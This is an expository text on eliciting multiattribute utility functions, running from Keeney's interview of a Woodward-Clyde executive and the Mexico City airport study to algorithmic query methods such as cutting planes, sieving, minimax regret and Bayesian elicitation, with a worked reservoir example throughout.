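When the independence conditions hold, an analyst needs only one curve and one constant per objective to specify the whole utility function. Analysts usually obtain these through an interview that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a real interview from start to finish. Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of American engineering firms that designed earth dams and chose sites for nuclear plants, wanted to weigh its financial goals against its professional ones. Keeney questioned Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms. Nair had helped to structure the problem, so he probably understood the questions better than most experts would.

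### Choosing attributes and their ranges

An attribute is the scale on which the analyst measures an objective. For the reservoir, the attribute for energy could be gigawatt-hours per year, from 0 to 500. For irrigation, it could be the share of the farmers' demand that the reservoir meets, from none to all. The analyst converts both to scales from 0 to 1, so policy A's score of 0.9 on energy means 450 gigawatt-hours per year. The ranges have to include every result the optimiser might produce, but if they are much wider than that, the expert has to judge situations that will never arise.

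Working on the scales can change what people think they want. Woodward-Clyde's planning committee measured the training of its staff by the average degree, counting a bachelor's as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. In 1972 it set 2.25 as the ideal. Keeney and Nair later tabulated the mixtures of degrees that produce each average. If a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate for the average to reach 2.25. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. He and Keeney also narrowed the range, which had run from 1 to 3, to between 1.5 and 2.5, because the company could not have existed in anything like its present form with an average near 1 or 3.

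The committee also reconsidered how to measure foreign business. It had counted the overseas centres the company covered, but a major reason for going abroad was to soften the effect of an American recession. Foreign fees as a percentage of American fees measured that protection more directly and were easier to calculate.

### Testing the independence conditions

The analyst can test utility independence by asking the same question under different circumstances. Suppose the analyst asks what guaranteed amount of energy would be as good as a coin toss between 0 and 500 gigawatt-hours in a year when the farmers get no water, and the reservoir expert says 250. The analyst then asks about a year when the farmers get all the water they want, and the expert again says 250. If the answers also agree for other coin tosses and other water levels, the analyst can treat energy as utility independent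 of irrigation. The analyst then repeats the test with the two objectives swapped.

At Woodward-Clyde, one test of preferential independence failed. Keeney and Nair had considered splitting salary increases into three attributes: raises for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. Nair would give up some of the company's retained earnings to give the candidates a raise, but how much depended on what the other two groups received. If their raises were large, fairness required more for the candidates too. The trade-off between two attributes therefore changed with the level of a third, which preferential independence does not allow.

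Keeney could solve this by fitting a separate function to the three salary attributes, or by merging them again and trusting the committee members to keep fairness in mind when they judged the total. He merged them because that was simpler, but this left fairness between the groups out of the formula. The committee also reduced the original twelve attributes to ten by dropping one as redundant and merging two that concerned the retirement plan. Salaries and incentive pay still overlapped a little, but after considerable checking Keeney and Nair accepted preferential independence as a reasonable approximation.

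### Measuring one objective at a time

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure result that the expert finds as good as the lottery. It often differs from the lottery's average result. Keeney gives the example of a project that kills half the fish in a stream, and another that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but most people prefer the sure loss. For them, the certainty equivalent of the lottery is a loss of more than half the fish.

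To measure a curve, the analyst gives the worst level of the attribute a utility of 0 and the best level a utility of 1. The certainty equivalent of a coin toss between the two must then have a utility of 0.5. Further coin tosses, which use the levels already measured, fill in the rest. Nair's answers for retained earnings, the profit that the company keeps, ran as follows, with all amounts as a percentage of fees:

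| Coin toss between | Nair's certainty equivalent | Utility of that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 8 | 5.5 | 0.875 |

The first coin toss has an average of 4, but Nair would have accepted a sure 2 in its place, so he was strongly risk-averse. Keeney then checked the curve with a different kind of question, the standard gamble. The analyst names a sure result and looks for the probability of the better result at which a gamble between a better and a worse result is equally good. Nair found a sure 4 as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of 8 and a 25% chance of 0. This gives 4 a utility of 0.75, the same as the first method gave.

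Some utility curves rise and then fall. Nair gave his ideal average degree level of 2.1 a utility of 1, and gave levels of 1.5 and 2.5 a utility of 0. If an engineer had assumed that more training is always better, the optimiser would have favoured a company staffed by people with doctorates.

The reservoir expert's answers about energy are simpler. The certainty equivalent of a coin toss between 0 and 500 gigawatt-hours is 250, between 0 and 250 it is 125, and between 250 and 500 it is 375. These points lie on a straight line, so the utility of energy is its score, e. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the answers for irrigation also lie on a straight line, so its utility is its score, i.

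### Finding the scaling constants

To combine the two curves, the analyst finds each scaling constant with a standard gamble that involves both objectives. The first option is a sure year with the best energy and the worst irrigation (500 gigawatt-hours and dry fields). The second is a lottery that gives the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The expert takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the sure year when p is 0.1. The analyst narrows the range until the expert is indifferent, at p = 0.4.

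The sure year therefore has a utility of 0.4, which is the scaling constant for energy, k₁. The analyst repeats the question for a year with the worst energy and the best irrigation. This time the expert is indifferent at 0.3, so k₂ is 0.3.

The two constants sum to 0.7. They would have to sum to 1 for the additive form to fit, so the analyst uses the multiplicative form and solves for its constant K:

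1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.7K + 0.12K²

Subtracting 1 + 0.7K from both sides leaves 0.3K = 0.12K², so K = 2.5. The utility function is then

1 + 2.5u = (1 + e)(1 + 0.75i)

and multiplying out gives

u = 0.4e + 0.3i + 0.3ei

The last term is the extra value of having energy and irrigation together.

| Policy | 0.4e | 0.3i | 0.3ei | Utility | Utility with rescaled additive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
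| A (0.9, 0.3) | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.531 | **0.643** |
| B (0.6, 0.65) | 0.240 | 0.195 | 0.117 | **0.552** | 0.621 |
| C (0.2, 0.95) | 0.080 | 0.285 | 0.057 | 0.422 | 0.521 |

B is the best policy. The final column is wrong because it uses a weighted sum, dividing 0.4 and 0.3 by 0.7 to get weights of about 0.57 and 0.43 that sum to 1. This omits the last term of the function. A leads B by 0.015 on the first two terms, but B leads by 0.036 on the third, so an analyst who omits it would recommend the wrong policy.

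Ten gambles of this kind, one for each attribute, would be a lot to ask, so Nair answered only one, about retained earnings. Keeney derived the other constants from comparisons of sure outcomes. For the retirement plan, whose assets could grow by 0 to 30% a year, Nair had to say what level of retained earnings with no growth in the plan would be as good as 30% growth with no retained earnings. He said 3% of fees. On his curve, 3% has a utility of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement plan is 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings.

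Keeney felt fairly confident about these ratios, but he called the one gamble that fixed the constants' absolute size a difficult question. Nair had to compare a guaranteed year of excellent retained earnings, with the other nine attributes at their worst, to a lottery between all ten at their best and all ten at their worst. He settled on a probability of 0.67, which made the constant for the retirement plan about 0.44. The ten constants summed to 4.505, far above 1, so K was close to its lower limit of −1. The committee explained this by saying that a company with high retained earnings could use the money to repair its other weaknesses.

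An expert's answers depend on the period the question covers. A company can recover from one year of bad results on almost every measure, but it may not survive five. Nair's probability was 0.75 when Keeney asked about a single year and 0.67 when he asked about averages over three years. A reservoir expert might likewise accept dry fields for one summer but not for ten, so the analyst has to state the period in every question.

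### Checking the answers

The analyst can compare each new answer with what the fitted function predicts. In the reservoir example, the function predicts that 375 gigawatt-hours with no irrigation is exactly as good as full irrigation with no energy, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If the expert says instead that 250 gigawatt-hours would be enough, that answer makes the constant for irrigation half the constant for energy, rather than the three quarters that the gambles implied.

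The analyst should then show the expert the conflict and ask which answer to change. There are three simple ways to remove it:

- If the expert lowers the irrigation constant to 0.2, A narrowly beats B, by 0.528 to 0.526.
- If the expert raises the energy constant to 0.6, A wins clearly, by 0.657 to 0.594.
- If the expert withdraws the figure of 250 and accepts 375, B remains the best.

The expert's choice therefore decides the policy, though this isn't true of every contradiction. If the expert had said 450 gigawatt-hours instead of 250, B would have come first whichever of the three corresponding changes the expert made.

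The analyst can also vary the constants to see which answers deserve more time. With the irrigation constant at 0.3, A overtakes B once the energy constant passes 0.45, so an expert who is unsure whether the probability was 0.4 or 0.5 has not yet settled which policy to recommend. With the energy constant at 0.4, B stays ahead unless the irrigation constant falls to about 0.21, where A overtakes it, or rises to 0.56, where C does. The expert's answer about irrigation can therefore be much rougher.

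Keeney did something similar with Nair's probability of 0.67, using a computer program to calculate what each of a range of alternative values would imply about other gambles. One gamble concerned a company with excellent retained earnings and ideal staff training but the worst level of everything else. Nair looked at the implications and kept his original number.

He then repeated the interview with every other member of the planning committee, which led to minor changes and a function they could all accept. The company used it mainly to help its officers discuss their disagreements, and Keeney stressed that the board would not follow it blindly. One participant, who had made such trade-offs all his life, said that until then the process had "always been somewhat fuzzy". The participants, who had put months into the exercise, reported being satisfied with it, but that does not show whether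 the company's decisions improved.

Larger groups can answer in writing. Keeney describes a 1974 study in which Krischer used a questionnaire to assess utility functions for 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with a cleft lip and palate. The four attributes were the cost of treatment and its effects on speech, hearing and appearance. Krischer found few differences among the clinicians or between clinicians and parents, and used one representative function to compare treatments.

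### Swing weighting

Many analysts use swing weighting, a quicker method that involves sure outcomes instead of gambles. The expert imagines that every objective is at its worst level and says which one they would most like to move, or swing, to its best level. That swing gets 100 points. The expert then rates each other swing against it, and the analyst divides each swing's points by the total to get its weight. Nair ranked his attributes this way before he gave any numbers, putting retained earnings first and staff training second.

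If the reservoir expert gives 100 points to the energy swing and 75 to the irrigation swing, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43. These are the rescaled weights that wrongly favoured A. Swing weighting gives the ratio between the constants but not their size, so it is enough only if the function is additive. Otherwise the analyst also has to ask the expert about at least one gamble.

Rating a swing at 75 points also assumes that the expert can say how much better one outcome is than another, which requires more than a ranking. Decision analysts call a function that captures these differences a measurable value function. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) says that the field may not understand this requirement well and that some popular textbooks, including Keeney and Raiffa's, do not mention it. Someone may feel that two improvements are equally large and still refuse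 to gamble one against the other at even odds, so points for sure outcomes cannot simply replace answers about lotteries.

Swing weighting improves on asking "How important is irrigation?" by specifying the range. An expert may consider irrigation vital in general but care little about raising it from 94% to 95% of demand. The weight measures how much the expert values moving from one end of the scale to the other, so it has no meaning unless both ends are specified.

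Suppose an additive function with weights of 0.5 each for energy and irrigation is correct for the original scales, so that B is best with a utility of 0.625. The analyst then notices that every policy scores between 0.3 and 0.95 on irrigation, and redraws that scale so that 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1. The new irrigation swing covers only 65% of the old one, so it is worth 0.325 instead of 0.5. Dividing 0.5 and 0.325 by their total gives weights of 0.61 for energy and 0.39 for irrigation.

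| Policy | Energy | Irrigation on the new scale | Utility with weights 0.61 and 0.39 | Utility with weights still at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.54 | **0.576** | 0.569 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.515 | **0.600** |

The corrected weights preserve the original ranking. If the analyst redraws the scale without correcting the weights, C moves from last place to first, although the expert's preferences have not changed.

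Woodward-Clyde had made this mistake before the interviews. In 1972 its committee divided the weights from the top down, giving half to financial growth and half to professional capabilities, then splitting each half among narrower goals. The committee never explicitly considered the attributes' ranges, which Keeney lists first among the exercise's shortcomings. It gave staff training a weight of only 0.075, below six other attributes, but Nair later ranked the swing in staff training second. The attributes and ranges had changed in the meantime, and one man had replaced a committee, so the change in method explains at most part of the difference.

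### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, also works from the top down and avoids gambles. The expert compares the objectives in pairs and says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 for equal to 9 for extreme. The analyst enters these ratios in a square matrix M and finds the weights w that solve

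M·w = λ·w

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists (the principal eigenvalue). The expert then compares the policies in pairs on each objective, which gives each policy a score in the same way. The scores on each objective sum to 1. The policy with the highest weighted sum of scores wins.

The method includes a check on whether the expert's answers are consistent. If energy is twice as important as irrigation, and irrigation is three times as important as the lake level, then energy should be six times as important as the lake level. When all the ratios agree, λ equals the number of objectives, n. Otherwise λ is larger, and (λ − n)/(n − 1) measures the inconsistency. Saaty's rule of thumb is to ask the expert to reconsider if this measure exceeds a tenth of its average for random answers. Practitioners like the method because the comparisons are simple and the check is automatic.

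The main objection is rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the other policies comes first. Suppose the reservoir expert considers the two objectives equally important, and the expert's ratios for the policies match their energy and irrigation scores exactly. The energy scores of A, B and C add up to 1.7 and the irrigation scores to 1.9, so A's total is half of 0.9/1.7 plus half of 0.3/1.9. The engineer then adds policy D, which scores 0.2 on energy and 0.9 on irrigation, and which C dominates.

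| Policy | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.344 | **0.290** |
| B | **0.348** | 0.274 |
| C | 0.309 | 0.222 |
| D | – | 0.213 |

The method recommends B when D is left off the list and A when D is included. Adding D raises the irrigation total from 1.9 to 2.8 but the energy total by only 0.2. Each unit of irrigation therefore counts for much less than before, while the weights stay at 0.5. This is the same mistake as with the redrawn scale, except that here the scale changes because the list of policies does. James Dyer made the general point in 1990 that weights produce arbitrary rankings if the expert gives them without reference to the policies' scores.

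Saaty and his supporters gave two replies. The first is that rank reversal can be reasonable, because people sometimes value an option for being rare, and a near-copy makes it less rare. That may be true of hats or paintings, but water does not become less useful to a farmer when an engineer adds another release plan to the list. The second reply changes the method. In the "ideal mode", the analyst divides each score by the highest score on that objective instead of by the total. D does not have the highest score on any objective, so adding it leaves B first. A new policy that beats the highest existing score on some objective can still reverse the ranking of the others, unless the expert reconsiders the weights. Keeney and Raiffa's interview avoids the problem because the analyst fixes both ends of every scale before asking for the constants, and a new policy within those ranges changes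 neither the scales nor the constants.

### The Mexico City airport

The best-known early application was to Mexico City's airport, which the city had grown around. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop the city's airport facilities for the rest of the century. The ministry wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north, according to Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote his doctoral dissertation on airport planning in Toronto.

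Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the study that summer as consultants to the ministry. Two officials, including the head of the ministry's airports department, directed it. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) puts the consultants' total time at 50 working days, which is little for a decision of this size. Keeney complained that analysts often spend several years modeling the consequences, after which the decision maker has perhaps a week to weigh them. He thought that moving a few months of that effort to studying preferences would often be worthwhile.

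The first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between the sites. It had six attributes:

- the cost of building and running the airports;
- their capacity;
- the time that travellers needed to reach them;
- safety;
- social disruption;
- noise.

The team adapted these attributes to cover effects over many years, estimated probabilities for the results, and assessed a utility function over all six by interviewing the Director of Airports. A second model compared government strategies and explicitly included less tangible factors such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. *Multiattribute preference analysis for transportation systems evaluation* (De Neufville and Keeney, 1973) used the case to discuss the method's strengths and limits for transport planning.

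Borins recounts that the consultants recommended a gradual approach, in which the government would improve the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. The ministry had wanted a different recommendation, although the preferences in the first model came from one of the country's own officials. The analysis strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but Keeney could not tell how much it affected the final decision.

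In 1974 the government expropriated land at Zumpango anyway. Local opposition prevented construction, and President Vicente Fox's government revoked the expropriation in 2001. That year the National Autonomous University compared the last two candidate sites, in the states of Hidalgo and Mexico, and concluded that neither "prevails over the other" on environmental and safety grounds (Los Angeles Times, *Mexico Airport Study Favors Neither Place*, 2001). Meanwhile the old airport's capacity grew to nearly 40 million passengers a year.

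Borins takes this as a sign of Raiffa's foresight. The history supports the advice to wait, but it provides little evidence about the utility function. Borins attributes the growth of old airports such as this one to changes such as better avionics and higher charges at peak times, none of which depends on how the Director of Airports traded noise against cost. A later government began to build a new airport at Texcoco, closer to the city, but its successor cancelled the project and opened another airport in the municipality of Zumpango in 2022.

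## How can an algorithm find the preferred policy with few questions?

In an interview like Nair's, an analyst decides what to ask next. A program can also do this, using the answers so far to choose the question that would help most. Most such programs ask only which of two outcomes the expert prefers. Most also assume a linear utility function, so only the weights are unknown.

### How an answer cuts the space of weights

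Suppose the expert prefers outcome x to outcome y. If w is the list of weights, then

w·(x − y) > 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The weights that would make the expert indifferent satisfy w·(x − y) = 0, which is the equation of a plane. The answer shows which side of the plane the expert's weights are on, and the program discards the other side.

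With two objectives whose weights sum to 1, the possible weights form a line from 0 to 1, and the plane cuts it at a single point. With three objectives, they form a triangle, and the plane cuts it along a line. For example, asking whether 0.1 more energy is better than 0.1 more irrigation divides the triangle in half.

In the reservoir example, an expert who prefers B to A has a weight on energy below about 0.54. If the expert also prefers B to C, the weight is above about 0.43. These two answers show that B is the best policy, although the weight could still be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.54. Finding the weight to within 0.01 by repeatedly halving the range of possible weights would take seven answers. For an expert with a weight of 0.8, one answer is enough, because anyone who prefers A to B has a weight in the range where A is best.

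The same geometry works for some curved utility functions. If the analyst has already measured a curve for each objective, an additive function is a weighted sum of the curves' values, so the boundary between the two answers to each comparison is still a plane. The boundary is also a plane for the multiplicative form with two objectives. With three or more, that form contains products of the unknown constants, so the boundary is curved.

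*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) adapts the analytic hierarchy process to look only for the best alternative. Comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 comparisons, many of them between alternatives that nobody would choose. After every answer, the paper's program ranks the alternatives and asks the expert to compare the leader with the highest-ranked alternative not yet compared with it. The program stops when the estimated probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the true best falls below 10%.

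Simulations with n alternatives allowed up to 2n questions beyond an initial set, and the stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of them. Among the runs that this rule ended, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5%, just within the guaranteed limit of 10%. The guarantee depends on the assumed size of the expert's errors being roughly right.

### How many questions a program needs

Zilberstein and colleagues use a counting argument to prove a lower limit on the number of queries needed for linear utility functions. Let d be the number of objectives and ε the largest error that the user will accept in the utility of any outcome. There are at least about (1/ε)^(d−1) weight lists so far apart that no single estimate is accurate enough for two of them. Each query has three possible answers (x, y or a tie), so Q queries can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers. If there are fewer sequences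 than weight lists, two experts whose weights are this far apart can give identical answers, and the program's error must exceed ε for at least one of them. Q must therefore be at least of the order of d·log(1/ε).

For six objectives and an error of 0.05, the count is about 14 questions, ignoring a constant factor. Reducing the error to 0.005 would add only about 10 more, but each extra objective adds about 3 at an error of 0.05.

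If the utility function isn't assumed to be linear, the number of questions can grow very quickly. Zilberstein and colleagues consider functions that are only monotone, meaning that more of any objective never makes an outcome worse. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with d. In their construction, each person is satisfied only by outcomes that do well on certain combinations of half the objectives, and the program has to find a combination that satisfies both people. There are 20 ways to choose half of 6 objectives and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20.

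This result shows that a program that asks few questions can't learn two people's arbitrary monotone functions well enough to combine them, so it has to assume some structure. It does not show that a single expert's best policy is always hard to find, because one person could name a combination that satisfies them. The functions in the proof also jump from 0 to 1, which few experts' preferences would do.

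Engineers may also assume linearity because of limits in their software. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that programs can learn non-linear functions, but that solvers for combinatorial problems, which search among huge numbers of discrete options, often cannot optimise them.

### Cutting planes and sieving

A cutting-plane method chooses each query so that its plane passes near the middle of the space of remaining weights. The program can then discard a large part of that space whichever answer the expert gives, whereas a plane near the edge might remove almost nothing.

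There are several ways to define the middle. Zilberstein and colleagues use the analytic center, which is the point that minimises

−Σ log wᵢ − Σ log(aⱼ·w + δ)

Each aⱼ is the outcome the expert preferred in one query minus the one they rejected. The constant δ allows for small errors. Ties add further terms. Each logarithm goes to minus infinity at one wall of the remaining region, so the minimum lies well away from every wall.

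For the reservoir, the analytic center starts at a weight of 0.5. The program then looks for two outcomes that are equally good at that weight, such as (0.4, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.4). If the expert prefers (0.4, 0.7), the weight is below 0.5, and with δ at zero the center moves to 0.21. With more objectives, many pairs of outcomes tie at the center, and the program picks a pair that differs in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.

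The next query would therefore test whether the weight is above or below 0.21. Although this is sensible for learning the weight, it is a poor way to choose among A, B and C, because C is best at every weight below 0.43. A program designed only to choose among these three policies would have the expert compare B and C, and the answer would determine which policy is best.

If the program treats every answer as exact, one mistake can rule out the true weight. Suppose the true weight is 0.47, and the expert must choose between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The first is better by only 0.023, and the expert picks the second by mistake. With δ at zero, the program discards every weight above 0.44, including the true one, and no later answer can bring it back. With δ at 0.05, it keeps weights up to 0.5, but correct answers also rule out fewer weights.

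*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) also shrinks a region with each comparison, but assumes that the expert never errs. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a curved utility function, tracking the lowest and highest curves that fit the answers. In its simulations, both curves ended up closer to the true curve than the curves from three other methods did.

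The analytic-center method shows the size of the remaining region at any time, but no one can predict how many queries it will need, and it sometimes stalls when the user wants high precision. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore combine it with sieving, which they adapted from a 2026 algorithm by Cohen-Addad and others.

Sieving looks for a favourite outcome instead of cutting up the weights. Consider all outcomes whose squared scores add up to 1. Among these, an expert with a linear utility function likes best the one whose scores are proportional to the weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. The program covers this set with a fine grid of candidates and repeats four steps:

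1. It draws a random sample of the candidates and adds the best one found so far.
2. The expert sorts the sample by comparing pairs.
3. The program removes every candidate that the sorted order proves to be no better than the top one, apart from a small tolerance.
4. It starts again with the remaining candidates, until few enough are left to compare directly.

The third step saves the most questions. Suppose the expert prefers B to A. The expert has then judged that giving up 0.35 of irrigation for 0.3 of energy is a bad exchange. A policy at (0.8, 0.4) would give up 0.25 of irrigation for 0.2 of energy, which is an even worse rate, so the program can rule it out without asking.

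Each round removes at least half the candidates on average, so the number of rounds is of the order of d·log(1/ε). The sample in each round has m members, where m is also of the order of d·log(1/ε), and sorting it takes of the order of m·log(m) comparisons. Multiplying this by the number of rounds gives an expected total of the order of

d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε))

This is above the lower limit, but it is a guarantee that the cutting-plane method lacks.

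The hybrid algorithm starts with a fixed number of cutting-plane queries, 30 in the heart study. If the remaining region is still too large, it builds the grid and removes every candidate that cannot beat the current favourite under any remaining weights. It then sieves the rest, using both the earlier and new answers. With six objectives and a tolerance of 0.05, the grid contains millions of candidates, and the program filters them in seconds.

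Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods on simulated experts with six objectives. At each level of precision, every method faced the same 20 random sets of weights and could ask at most 250 questions. Without noise, the results were as follows:

- Random questions never reached the target.
- Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at the finer precisions.
- The analytic-center method needed up to about 50.
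- The hybrid needed fewer than either of its components and fewer than a minimax-regret method.
- Attribute-wise binary search, a 2024 method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik that comes close to the theoretical limit, needed about as many as the hybrid.

The hybrid's advantage over binary search appeared only when the simulated experts made errors. The researchers added a random amount between −δ and δ to the utilities before each comparison. Binary search's error increased most as δ grew, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. But the hybrid's error still approached 0.35, seven times the target, at the highest noise level. With two objectives, an error of that size could turn a weight of 0.5 into 0.32 and change the best reservoir policy from B to C. The simulated errors were also random and bounded, whereas a real expert may err in the same direction every time.

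When the answers are noisy, small errors can build up in sieving because the program reaches some conclusions by adding up many comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues show how to limit this by rejecting conclusions that rely too heavily on the answers, but the guarantee on the number of questions then no longer automatically applies.

### Comparing whole policies

The queries so far are about hypothetical outcomes. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead ask users to compare policies that the operator could carry out. They assume a known model of the environment and a linear utility function.

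The program first computes the best policy for each objective separately, and the expert picks the one they like most. In the reservoir example, these policies are A for energy and C for irrigation. An expert with a weight of 0.47 slightly prefers C, which becomes the benchmark. To find how much A is worth relative to C, the program then has the expert compare A with mixtures of C and a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. For example, the expert might have to choose between A for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of "do nothing".

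The program adjusts the probability by repeated halving until the expert cannot tell the options apart, which happens at about 97%. So the utility of A is 0.97 times that of C, and

0.3 + 0.6w = 0.974 × (0.95 − 0.75w)

which gives w = 0.47. This is close to the standard gamble from Keeney and Raiffa's interview, except that the prizes are policies. With k objectives, the program needs at most k − 1 such ratios, and the total number of queries is of the order of k·log(k/ε). Here ε is the smallest difference in utility that the user can notice.

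If the expert cannot notice differences below 0.02, A and C seem equal. The ratio is then 1 and the calculated weight is 0.48, which still selects B. The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests, because the bound on the lost utility shrinks only with the cube root of ε. Halving the bound requires an expert who can notice differences one-eighth as large. Shao and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

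It is hard to show somebody a policy. Few people could judge a table of gate settings for every water level and month, and a single simulated year may be misleadingly good or bad. Shao and colleagues prove that k + 1 example runs, each with a suitable probability, are always enough to reproduce a policy's value vector exactly. Suppose one policy for getting to the airport is to drive, which takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours after an accident, and the other is to take a train that always takes an hour. A random sample of runs could miss the accidents.

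But a traveller who sees the accidents and has a flight to catch may well choose the train out of caution. A linear function implies that the traveller cares only about the average time, which is 54 minutes by road, so the program would wrongly treat this caution as evidence about the weights.

### Minimax regret

If the operator needs only one policy, the program can ignore any uncertainty about the weights that does not affect the choice. Minimax-regret methods do this by measuring how much a policy could lose. The regret of a policy is the utility lost by using it instead of the best one. When the program knows only that the weights lie in a region W, it considers the worst case for each policy π and chooses the policy for which this worst case is least bad:

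MMR(W) = min over π of max over w in W of max over π′ of [w·V(π′) − w·V(π)]

V(π) is the value vector of π, and π′ is any rival policy. The criterion goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, and the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his colleagues developed it into a method of elicitation. A common rule is to ask about the current choice and its strongest rival, and to stop once the largest possible regret is acceptable. The table shows the largest regret for each reservoir policy as the answers come in:

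| Answers so far | Possible weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | **0.30** | 0.70 |
| B over A | 0 to 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.30 | **0.08** |
| B over A and B over C | 0.43 to 0.54 | 0.07 | **0** | 0.08 |

Before any questions, B is the safest choice. After the expert says they prefer B to A, the program switches to C, because most of the remaining weights favour C and choosing B could still lose 0.30 if the expert cares only about irrigation. An operator who would accept a loss of 0.1 could stop after this answer. The next answer reduces the regret to zero.

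*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) applies the minimax-regret criterion to step-by-step decisions with uncertain rewards. Computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm starts with a few rival policies, each paired with a reward function under which it does well, and finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against these pairs. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until no new pair increases the regret.

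The strongest rival must be a policy that is optimal for some possible reward function. There may be thousands of such policies, so Regan and Boutilier keep a small selection. While the user is thinking about a question, the program drops rivals that earlier answers have eliminated and computes new ones.

The program asks the expert questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this situation at least b?" To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the remaining uncertainty about each reward by how often the current policy would collect it, and picks the reward with the largest product. It therefore seldom asks about rewards that the policy almost never collects. It sets b halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible for the chosen reward.

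One test of this method used a model of a system that helps people with dementia complete tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing intrusiveness or call a caregiver. Twelve numbers describe how good it is to finish the task and how bad it is to delay, interrupt the person or call for help. In simulation, the largest possible regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 queries, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60. When the selection of rivals stayed fixed, reaching 20% took almost 35 queries, and the regret then stalled at about 18%.

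Twelve queries is impressively few, at one per unknown number. But the simulated answers were always correct, and a real caregiver may find it hard to say whether an interruption is worse than losing 3.5 units of reward.

Asking fewer questions also makes the answers less reusable. Suppose that, after the two answers in the table, a new turbine makes possible a policy with 0.75 on energy and 0.52 on irrigation. It beats B if the weight is above about 0.46. The program can't tell from the answers whether it is, so it has to question the expert again. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights themselves. They show that low regret and accurate weights are equivalent if the program calculates regret over all outcomes on their sphere of candidates instead of over the current policies. The largest regret is then half the square of the largest possible error in the weights.

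### Probabilities over utility functions

Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each possible weight is. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible utility function and update the probabilities after each answer. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed starting from the utility functions of similar people and always asking the question with the highest value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. Their method stops asking questions when the expected loss from the recommended decision is small enough.

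Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the reservoir expert. B then has the highest expected utility, 0.625. If the program first asks the expert to compare A and C, there are two possible results:

- With a probability of 48%, the expert prefers C, which then has an expected utility of 0.77.
- With a probability of 52%, the expert prefers A, which then has an expected utility of 0.74.

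The average is 0.756, so the question is worth about 0.131. Knowing the weight exactly would be worth only 0.134, so this one question provides 98% of that benefit. It doesn't mention B, which the program would have chosen without asking. It also limits the regret to 0.04 whatever the answer, whereas comparing B with A limits it only to 0.08. Asking about the current choice is therefore a convenient shortcut, but it doesn't always produce the best question.

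Probabilities also make it easier to deal with mistakes. A common assumption is that the expert compares utilities blurred by random noise with standard deviation σ, so that

P(expert picks x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a noise level of 0.1, an expert facing a true difference of 0.023 picks the better outcome only 56% of the time. The program therefore learns little from such an answer, and a wrong one makes the true weight less probable without ruling it out.

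Zilberstein and colleagues object that the results depend on the starting probabilities and the assumed noise, that the calculations can be slow, and that the method usually offers no worst-case guarantees. In the reservoir example, the 98% figure would change if the starting probabilities put most experts' weights near 0.5.

Bayesian methods can also learn nonlinear utility functions. A Gaussian process defines a probability distribution over possible utility functions without fixing their form. It assumes that similar outcomes have similar utilities, and it estimates each outcome's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program can then ask the expert about outcomes with high estimated utility or high uncertainty.

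### Rankings, pairs and Amsterdam's traffic lights

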